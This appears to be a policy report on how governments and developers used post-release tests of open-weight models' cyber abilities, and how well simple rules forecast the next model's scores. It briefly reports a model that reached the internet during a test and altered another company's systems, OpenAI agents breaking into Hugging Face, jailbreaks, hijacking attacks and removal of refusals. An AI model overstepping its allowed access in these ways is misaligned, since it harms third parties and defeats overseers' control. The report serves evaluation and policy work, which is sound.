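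## What governments and developers did with the findings

The US government had a plan for using tests like these before most of the tested models existed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it on July 30, 2024, in response to an executive order from President Biden. In its *FACT SHEET* (2024), NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models for new risks but not to restrict the ones then available.

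NTIA had also considered restricting weights and actively promoting openness. In its full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It thought a ban would also limit the research needed to settle the question. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It warned that poor monitoring could use up public money without making anyone much safer.

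### Collect, evaluate, act

The plan has three steps. First, the government collects evidence by testing models, paying for outside research and, where the law allows, requiring audits. Agencies keep a list of specific risks, and for each they choose leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses.

In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA used the abilities of closed models as its main leading indicator of what open models would later do. It expected open models to show similar behaviour "within months or years", so it wanted closed models tested closely, especially those ahead of the best open ones.

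In the second step, the government compares the indicators with the thresholds. It also measures the lag between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model gaining it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". The lag matters because a restriction on weights works best before open-weight models have the ability. Post-release evaluation is useful in this plan because measuring the lag requires testing open-weight models as well as closed ones.

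The organisations that advised NTIA disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said open developers had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate. UK AISI's mid-2026 figure of four to seven months for cyber capabilities is shorter than any of these, though it comes from different tests.

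The third step is to act once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The government could require a licence before release, or let developers offer a model only as a hosted service. It could also restrict dangerous materials instead of the weights, or help likely victims strengthen their defences.

NTIA left the actual thresholds to specialists, but its appendix uses a grid about weapons to illustrate how officials might decide when to act. One axis is how much education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and the other is how hard it is to buy the materials. In this example, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions.

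NTIA had a reason for not setting a simple numerical threshold. Biden's order defined the models of concern partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. By the time NTIA reported, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet that definition, was outperforming the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. But without a threshold, an agency can track a rising indicator for years without having to decide whether to act.

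### Which parts exist

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but CAISI and its predecessor put much of the first step in place anyway. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from 2024 and have since been updated. The agreements let CAISI study NTIA's main leading indicator. Its comparisons of Chinese and American models come close to measuring the runway.

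The biggest gap is in biology. NTIA's worked example was about weapons, but the published CAISI results on Chinese models mostly cover cyber and general ability.

NTIA also wanted the government to publish test results as far as possible. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), arguing that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. Three weeks later CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, followed by its results on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Whatever the pause covered, it did not keep reports on Chinese open-weight models from the public for long, though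 there is no evidence that Budd's letter led to their publication.

The new order, signed by Trump on June 2, contains the closest equivalent to NTIA's second step. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of cyber ability and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Two officials, David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, pushed for wording that would rule out mandatory licences, one of the responses NTIA had wanted to keep available.

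The order came two months after Anthropic withheld its closed model Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. NTIA's leading indicator had worked roughly as intended, because a closed model showed the ability first and the government reacted. But the government reacted by writing a review process for closed models.

The government also had less time than it may have thought. The White House showed the finished framework to companies on August 4. On August 25, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored nearly as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The government had between four and five months before an open-weight model came that close on the test, and all but three weeks had passed when companies saw the framework.

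### A voluntary review for closed models

Under the US programme, a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

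On the day officials presented this to companies, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke on stage with the chief executive of Reflection AI at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He said the administration wanted to make American open-source AI competitive and the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that a traditional set of regulations would be obsolete 48 hours after officials finished it.

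MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying for open models by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. They were responding to hints from officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before the meetings, and Nvidia staff took part in them. The timing fits MacCarthy's account but doesn't prove it.

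Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the framework on more practical grounds in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He said it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington, so it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

Critics replied that the exclusion favours those very models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework might give Chinese companies an advantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some American companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

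MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the fullest case against the exclusion. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August definition, that decision alone would exempt it from the review, even though Meta could no longer withdraw the model if something went wrong.

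A common objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. His reply is weak because a closed developer can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer and can cut off an account. A stronger reply, which he does not make, is that the American review mainly covers cyber ability, which modified versions of a model normally keep. Reviewing ability is more useful for an open model than for a closed one because the review is the last chance to hold the open model back.

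MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He thinks it could enforce a ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which are subject to American law. This might work fairly well for models as large as Kimi K3, because few people can run them at home. He acknowledges that a ban would do little about servers abroad, and he hopes that China would cooperate on a few narrow dangers.

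Hoefer is right about the cases so far. The open-weight models that most worried testers in 2026 came from Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and a voluntary American review would probably have missed them even without the exclusion. Moonshot AI, for example, did not submit Kimi K3. The exclusion matters more for American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI. Reflection AI released its Beam model in November, and the August definition would not have covered it.

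### Where the programme stands

The exclusion began to look temporary almost at once. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a similar account in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), reporting that models exempt at first might face review after a leap in ability. By August 13 the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), which relies on WIRED's reporting.

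There has been no public sign since then that the change has taken effect. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because the White House had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants it published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

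At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek did not sign.

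Transformer reported a threshold that Washington could adopt for open models, which is the cyber ability of Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably crossed it already, at least on simulated networks, but Kimi's developer has no obligation to submit anything.

No finding about a released model is known to have triggered NTIA's third step. Axios reports that the administration has considered an order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches, a trade blacklisting, and an official warning against using the models. But the first of these dates from 2025, before most of the tests, and officials' main public complaint in the summer of 2026 was that Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation.

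### When European rules treat two models as one

The European Union, unlike the United States, has specified in writing when a developer may rely on the results for an earlier model. Developers can voluntarily use its general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from them.

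The code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. For example, the developer can skip the outside evaluation that the code normally requires. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The developer must also not foresee any new way for the model to cause serious harm, or know of any change in its design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk.

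A developer also has to know the reference model well, including its behavior and safeguards. The code is therefore stricter than the comparisons OpenAI and Meta used for gpt-oss and Code World Model, in which a rival's released model could serve as the baseline even if the rival had barely tested it. But the code still allows minor gains, which could build up gradually, as Özcan and colleagues warn.

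GLM-5.3 would clearly fail this test with GLM-5.2 as the reference, because it scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. But quick benchmarks can be misleading. For example, a developer that relied only on the first run by Japan's AI Safety Institute might have concluded that GLM-5.3 was safer.

In separate guidelines, also from July 2025, the European Commission says that if the original developer continues to train the same base, the result is the same model at a later stage. By Z.ai's account of how it made GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the two would count as one model, and Z.ai would have to keep its risk assessment up to date as the model's abilities grew.

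If someone else modifies the model, that person takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original).

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. For a model with systemic risk, the number is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

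Few of the derivatives in the cases so far would come near this threshold. The Llama 2 derivative from the 2023 hackathon would have needed thousands of times as much computing power to cross it. A person who strips the refusals from a model and publishes the result would normally stay far below it too. The rule spares small companies heavy paperwork when they adapt a model, which is a sensible aim. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because removing safeguards takes little of it.

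The EU adopted the AI Act and its code of practice before CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, so those findings cannot have prompted them. The rules' effect on the models in question is uncertain. The AI Act covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, but no Chinese company was among the code's first signatories.

### Warnings and advice to defenders

On August 17, Greg Brockman told companies to prepare for a model whose weights were not yet public. His warning came closest to the use that forecasters have in mind, but it was not based on a test of a released model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that he linked to Z.ai's launch page, where the scores came from Z.ai itself. OpenAI also had another reason to talk about defence that month, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

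Brockman may have relied on tests of released models for his estimate of the lag, since UK AISI had published a similar figure in July. OpenAI could also have measured the lag itself.

UK AISI responded to its December results on Kimi K3.1 Pro by repeating official advice to invest in basic security controls. The British government has promoted such measures, including prompt software updates, through its Cyber Essentials scheme since 2014. The test gives any company that had planned to replace its old systems by 2029 a reason to start sooner, if it takes the institute's forecast for 2027 seriously. Nobody has yet shown how many companies have changed their plans.

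Some developers have released safeguards that are separate from the models themselves. In the week of SaferAI's report on GLM-5.2, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter for text and images, and Cisco released Antares, a group of open-weight models for finding flaws in code. The Next Web presents both as part of an effort to add guardrails to open models. The companies must have started work well before SaferAI published its results, so those results can't have prompted the work.

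Developers have used tests of released models most directly to justify further releases, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta did with Code World Model. In both cases, the findings influenced the decision to release the weights.

### Chinese measures

Two Chinese companies took unusual steps during the year. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for 11 days, and Moonshot AI removed security data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both said they were responding to their own measurements of the new models, made before the weights were public, which supports testing before release. Outside reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 may have made the companies more cautious, but neither company has said so, and the report on K3 was mostly reassuring.

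China's rules focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web. President Xi Jinping supports open weights and stresses "human control" over AI. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

In October, China proposed export controls on hacking-related AI, which was a change of emphasis. Two obvious possible reasons are the growing hacking ability of Chinese models and the wish to keep a valuable technology at home. No published test result is known to have prompted the proposal.

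## How well one release's results predicted the next

Few of the officials and companies that read these test results said publicly what they expected from the next model. But the same tests have been run on enough models to check how well three simple forecasting rules would have worked.

### Three rules on the same outcomes

Someone who reads a test report and assumes nothing more will expect the next open-weight model to do about as well as the last one. This is the no-change rule, where S is the score on a test:

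S(next) = S(last).

A reader who has noticed that models improve might extend the trend of earlier open-weight models. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the trend rule works better with odds:

O(next) = O(last) × g^m.

Here O is the odds of success, *g* is the factor by which the odds grew each month between the last two open-weight models, and *m* is the number of months until the next one.

The lag rule looks at closed models instead. It predicts that an open-weight model released at time *t* will match the best closed model of L months earlier:

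S_open(t) = S_closed(t − L).

The table sets L to the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated in July 2026. It uses the best closed model that was released in that window and has a score on the same test. A dash means comparable scores are missing.

| Outcome | No change | Trend | Lag | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench | 40% | 44% | 47% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking on CVE-Bench | 37% | 37% | 67% | 51% |
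| Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", average step | 11 | – | 16 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | 32% | 41% | 57% | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot AI's exploit test | 86% | over 90% | – | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on Doing Life, average step | – | – | 19 | 20 |

Three rows have a percentage from every rule. On those rows, the average error is 12 percentage points for the no-change rule, 10 for the trend rule and 9 for the lag rule. With so few rows, this ranking means very little.

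The direction of the errors is more informative. Predicting too low is the more serious error, because a company that prepares for a weaker model than it gets may be hacked, while overpreparing wastes some money. The no-change and trend rules both predicted scores at least 13 points too low for the two big jumps in the table, by Kimi K2 Thinking on CVE-Bench and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The lag rule was too high for Kimi K2 Thinking, probably because open-weight models were further behind in 2025, but it came close on each of the three 2026 outcomes it covers.

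The no-change rule predicts K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot AI's exploit test surprisingly well, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had already reached 86%. But Moonshot AI published the two scores together, so nobody could have used one to forecast the other. A forecast based on Moonshot AI's own previous model, Kimi K3, would have been 48 points too low.

The choice of predecessor also matters in the 2025 rows. NIST's table shows that gpt-oss, released in the same month as DeepSeek V3.1, scored 49.5% on Cybench and 42.2% on CVE-Bench. If gpt-oss is used as the predecessor, the no-change rule is no longer exactly right on Cybench but is more accurate on CVE-Bench.

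The lag rule has a similar weakness, which the table doesn't show. Its forecast for GLM-5.3 was good because a lag of just over four months based it on Mythos Preview. A five-month lag would have based it on the closed models released in March, before the jump. CAISI's table has no ExploitBench scores for those models, but two closed models released after Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored only 41% and 38%. So with a five-month lag, the forecast would probably have been at least 13 points too low, no better than the trend rule's.

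### Two forecasts with dates

The lag rule can also predict when open-weight models will reach a given level:

T_open = T_closed + L.

Selected companies got access to Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, according to Epoch AI. A lag of 4 to 7 months from that date would end between August 7 and November 7. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within that range, on August 25, 4.6 months after Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic had expected the ability to build complete exploits to spread "eventually", and they conclude that models with this ability "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) is slightly more cautious.

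GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Mythos 5, provides better evidence about attacks on simulated networks. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably surpassed Mythos Preview too. Maier notes that Moonshot AI promised to release the K3.1 Pro weights by November 4, three days before the forecast window closed.

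Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, so the same rule forecasts a date between October 9, 2026 and January 9, 2027. Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro on October 24 and published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. The forecast was right for network attacks, but nobody has published a comparison of how well the two models write exploits.

The forecast for Mythos 5 looks different on other tests. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. By that measure, an open-weight model had caught up by mid-August, eight weeks before the forecast window opened. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in the six-hour version of ExploitGym it completed 130 tasks, against 247 for Mythos 5.

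CyberGym probably deserves the least weight of the three. Epoch AI suspects that the best models already score about as high on it as they can. Crashing a program also falls far short of finding a flaw that an attacker can use. Cornelißen notes that the original CyberGym research produced 759 crashes, of which people confirmed only nine by hand as previously unknown flaws.

### How much two correct forecasts prove

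Two correct forecasts out of two are some evidence for the rule, but not much. Suppose, for illustration, that the true lag for each new ability were equally likely to be anything from 1 to 12 months. A three-month window would then be right by luck 3/11, or 27%, of the time, and two such forecasts would both be right about 7% of the time. But at the 95% confidence level, two successes in two tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. A third success would raise that limit only to 29%.

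The two outcomes aren't independent either. Chinese companies released both models in the same half-year, and each model gained its new skills from more post-training on an existing base. If something specific to 2026 made that kind of training unusually productive, it made both forecasts more accurate.

Testers also have some freedom in choosing the comparison. They can nearly always find a closed model that a new open-weight model resembles, and usually a test that shows the resemblance. To its credit, AISI ran K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on the same new ranges, but it never predicted that K3.1 Pro would match Mythos 5 by a particular date.

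Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, now allows a stricter test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models have solved it, while K3.1 Pro failed all twelve attempts. A forecaster could publish the dates four and seven months after the release of the first closed model that solved it, then check whether an open-weight model solves it between those dates.

### What tests of open-weight models add

The lag rule takes its scores from closed models, but open-weight models still need to be tested because the rule needs a value for L, which can only be measured by testing both.

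The July update, based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro after their release, turned two missed forecasts into correct ones. With AISI's older lag of 6 to 10 months, the forecast for Mythos Preview's level would have been October 7, 2026 to February 7, 2027, but the weights of GLM-5.3 came out six weeks before that window opened. The forecast for Mythos 5's level would have been December 9, 2026 to April 9, 2027, starting about five weeks too late for K3.1 Pro. The new figure moved the start of each window two months earlier and the end three months earlier, so a hospital that used it would have had an earlier deadline for its patches.

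The lag of open-weight models can also depend on the skill tested. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in overall ability but only four in cyber, while AISI found it almost seven months behind on long network attacks. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes AISI's result as a sign that open-weight models can look strong while lacking some of the closed models' ability to generalise. Anthropic sells closed models, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a related conclusion, that the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of hacking than with keeping a long attack going reliably.

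Using the longer lag for network attacks, though a natural choice, would have made this forecast worse. It would have predicted January 2027, seven months after Mythos 5, but K3.1 Pro reached that level two months sooner. Reliability over long tasks may be the kind of weakness that more reinforcement learning fixes quickly, although one model is weak evidence for that.

### Errors that make a model look weaker or stronger

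All of these forecasts inherit the errors in the scores. An error that affects both models equally does no harm to the lag. On CAISI's ability scale,

error in L ≈ (e_open − e_closed) / b,

where *e* is the number of points by which a test understates each model, and *b* is the average progress of closed models, about 58 points a month. If a test understates both models by 100 points, the lag is still right. If it understates the open-weight model by 100 and the closed one by 42, the lag comes out a month too long.

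Poor fit between a model and the testing software can cause a far bigger error than that. When Japan's AI Safety Institute corrected its settings, GLM-5.3's average on ExploitBench rose from 0.61 to 8.34 points out of 16, according to 日本時事新聞. If those averages are treated as success rates, which is crude, the odds of success rose about 27-fold. That is about 575 points on CAISI's scale, or ten months of progress, which is larger than any lag in this field. The same correction raised GLM-5.2 by only about 40 points.

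Most mismatches have milder effects. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without its recommended prompt. AISI thinks its own set-up also slightly understates what open-weight models can do. If so, the true lag is slightly shorter than 4 to 7 months, and forecast windows should start a little earlier. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro both arrived in the first half of their windows, which is consistent with a shorter lag.

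Results can also come from the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI points out that some early results for Mythos Preview came from an internal version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Anyone who used the early scores would have underestimated how far behind open-weight models were.

#### Token budgets

A test with too small a token budget doesn't show what a model could do with more. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that success on AISI's ranges was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, while GLM-5.2 had stalled at around step 11. A larger budget would therefore probably have helped the closed models more, so the limit made the gap look smaller than it was. For a model that uses a lot of tokens, such as Kimi K3, the limit may have made the gap look larger.

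Results also depend on how testers count tokens. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so counting all tokens equally would use up its budget on repeated text. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. This is a sensible compromise, but a different weighting would favour different models.

On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Attackers care about money rather than tokens, so a test that allows each model the same number of attempts understates what an attacker can do with the cheaper one.

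#### Refusals

A refusal counts as a failure in a capability test unless the tester accounts for it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the institute overcame these refusals by repeating the request a few times. Recording them as failures would have understated the model's skill, since any user could also have asked again.

CAISI left the trained refusals in place on every model it compared, so any refusals would have lowered the scores of both the open and closed models. This may not matter much for the closed models, because the public can't remove their refusals. But a criminal with the GLM-5.2 weights can remove that model's refusals, so its score may understate the threat.

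#### Tests that everyone passes or fails

Any forecasting rule looks accurate on a test that is too easy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek R1 scored 87.5% in January 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% in November, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. The no-change rule was off by only 1.8 points, but these scores don't measure hacking ability. CAISI's mathematics tests are also too easy. On one contest, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error, so the open-weight lag estimated from that contest would be zero or negative.

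The strongest models can be too capable for existing tests to measure. Anthropic said that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it announced the model, so it had to let the model find and attack unknown flaws in real software. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards, which made it possible to put a number in the forecast for GLM-5.3.

The highest possible score on ExploitGym may be well below 100%. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in Z.ai's version of the test, which is 15% of the total but about 23% of the tasks achievable under Epoch AI's maximum.

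Tests that are too hard are worse for forecasting, because a score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from succeeding. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began solving some of it in early 2026. GLM-5.2 solved none of it in the summer, but Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, became the first open-weight model with a verified success. The no-change rule would have predicted another zero. So would the trend rule, because it multiplies the previous odds by a growth factor, and zero odds stay at zero. The lag rule, with a lag of around half a year, would have predicted the first successes at about the right time.

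Partial progress on a task can be an early sign that a later model will complete it. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack, according to Irregular. Kimi K3 now has a similar record on FrontierCyber, Irregular's collection of open-ended research on real targets. It made meaningful progress but had no verified successes, and it would be rash to treat their absence as reassuring.

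Partial scores are hard to extrapolate. According to TechInformed, later steps in "The Last Ones" need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge than earlier ones. Going from step 11 to step 17 may therefore be much easier than going from 17 to 23.

Most of these errors make a model look weaker than it is. The main exception is memorization. A model that reproduces memorized answers to a public test, as GLM-5.3 sometimes did, will score higher than it would on new software.

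### What research on forecasting has found

The lag rule gives no more than L months of notice, because forecasters can't apply it until the closed model comes out. To look further ahead, they need to predict the closed models too, or find a way to predict difficult skills from easier ones.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto took the second approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing power that went into training it. Researchers normally obtain one by training many models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues used the test results of about 100 publicly available models instead. They found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between the models, and that families of models differ mainly in how efficiently they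 turn computing power into those abilities. In simplified form,

C = a_f × log(computing power) + c_f, and S = σ(w × C + d),

where C is a model's general ability, *a_f* and *c_f* belong to its family, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses. Once *w* and *d* are known for a difficult task, a forecaster can predict the score from much simpler tests. Ruan and colleagues did this successfully for GPT-4's performance as an agent.

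This supports thezvi's argument about Kimi K3, that a strong general model would soon be good at hacking. But K3 itself was much worse at hacking than its general ability implied, and it took more post-training to bring K3.1 Pro up to that level. The formula also has trouble with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. They share a base model, so the formula predicts the same score for both if it counts only the computing power used in pretraining.

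Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried the method on agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They compared six ways of forecasting on 38 existing models, then predicted general ability from release dates, and scores from general ability. For the beginning of 2026, they expected 54% on SWE-Bench Verified from an agent with simple tools and 87% from the best specially built agent. CAISI, which uses simple tools, had already measured 67% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, and it measured 79% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The forecast for agents with simple tools was about 25 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out reasoning models' gains from thinking for longer.

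Trends in cyber ability have also predicted later results poorly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the faster trend. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the older rate and 2.4 at the newer one.

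On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). An error of 7 months is as long as the top of AISI's range for open-weight models' lag behind closed ones. A forecast made in March 2026 by extending a straight line through the closed models and adding the lag would have put GLM-5.3's exploit-writing in 2027. The lag rule did better because it started from a model that already existed.

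### Which findings last

Some findings have predicted later results much better than others, and the most reliable is that people can remove a model's refusals. This was true of Llama 2 in 2023, and no later open-weight release in these cases has proved resistant. A forecaster can assume it will be true of the next release unless the developer demonstrates otherwise. Better filtering of dangerous material from the training data could limit what people gain by removing the refusals, but it wouldn't prevent the removal.

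General ability has risen with nearly every leading release, and it seldom falls when a developer adds more training. A further rise is close to certain and its size is roughly predictable, as estimates of the lag mostly fall between three and eight months. If GLM-5.2 can do graduate-level science, a reader can safely assume that its successors will too.

Forecasts of a specific dangerous skill are much less reliable. Performance at writing exploits more than doubled between two GLM models with the same base, and Kimi K3 was poor at it despite being good at ordinary programming. Developers can also hold a skill back, as Moonshot AI did with K3.1 Pro, although what it removed made little difference. When a model scores high, the next one usually scores at least as high, but a low score is a poor guide to the next model. The zeros in July's results were the worst predictors of later results.

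Behavioural tendencies are the least likely to carry over to the next release, because a developer can easily change them. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with almost every malicious request under a common jailbreak, while GLM-5.2, released a year later by another company, refused most of them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. That result is useful to a company that wants to deploy GLM-5.2, but it would be unwise to assume that GLM-5.3 is as resistant without testing it. It would be equally unwise to assume that later models share GLM-5.3's tendency to ignore instructions, which AsiaOne reports from Irregular's tests.

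Tendencies last longer across releases when outside conditions, such as political rules, sustain them. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as R1-0528, which a different company made, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese developers have to satisfy the same political rules, so the next Chinese model will probably be similar. Models have also been consistently willing to help with hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro all attempted the attacks that government testers gave them, and no rule in either country has yet given their developers a strong reason to change that.
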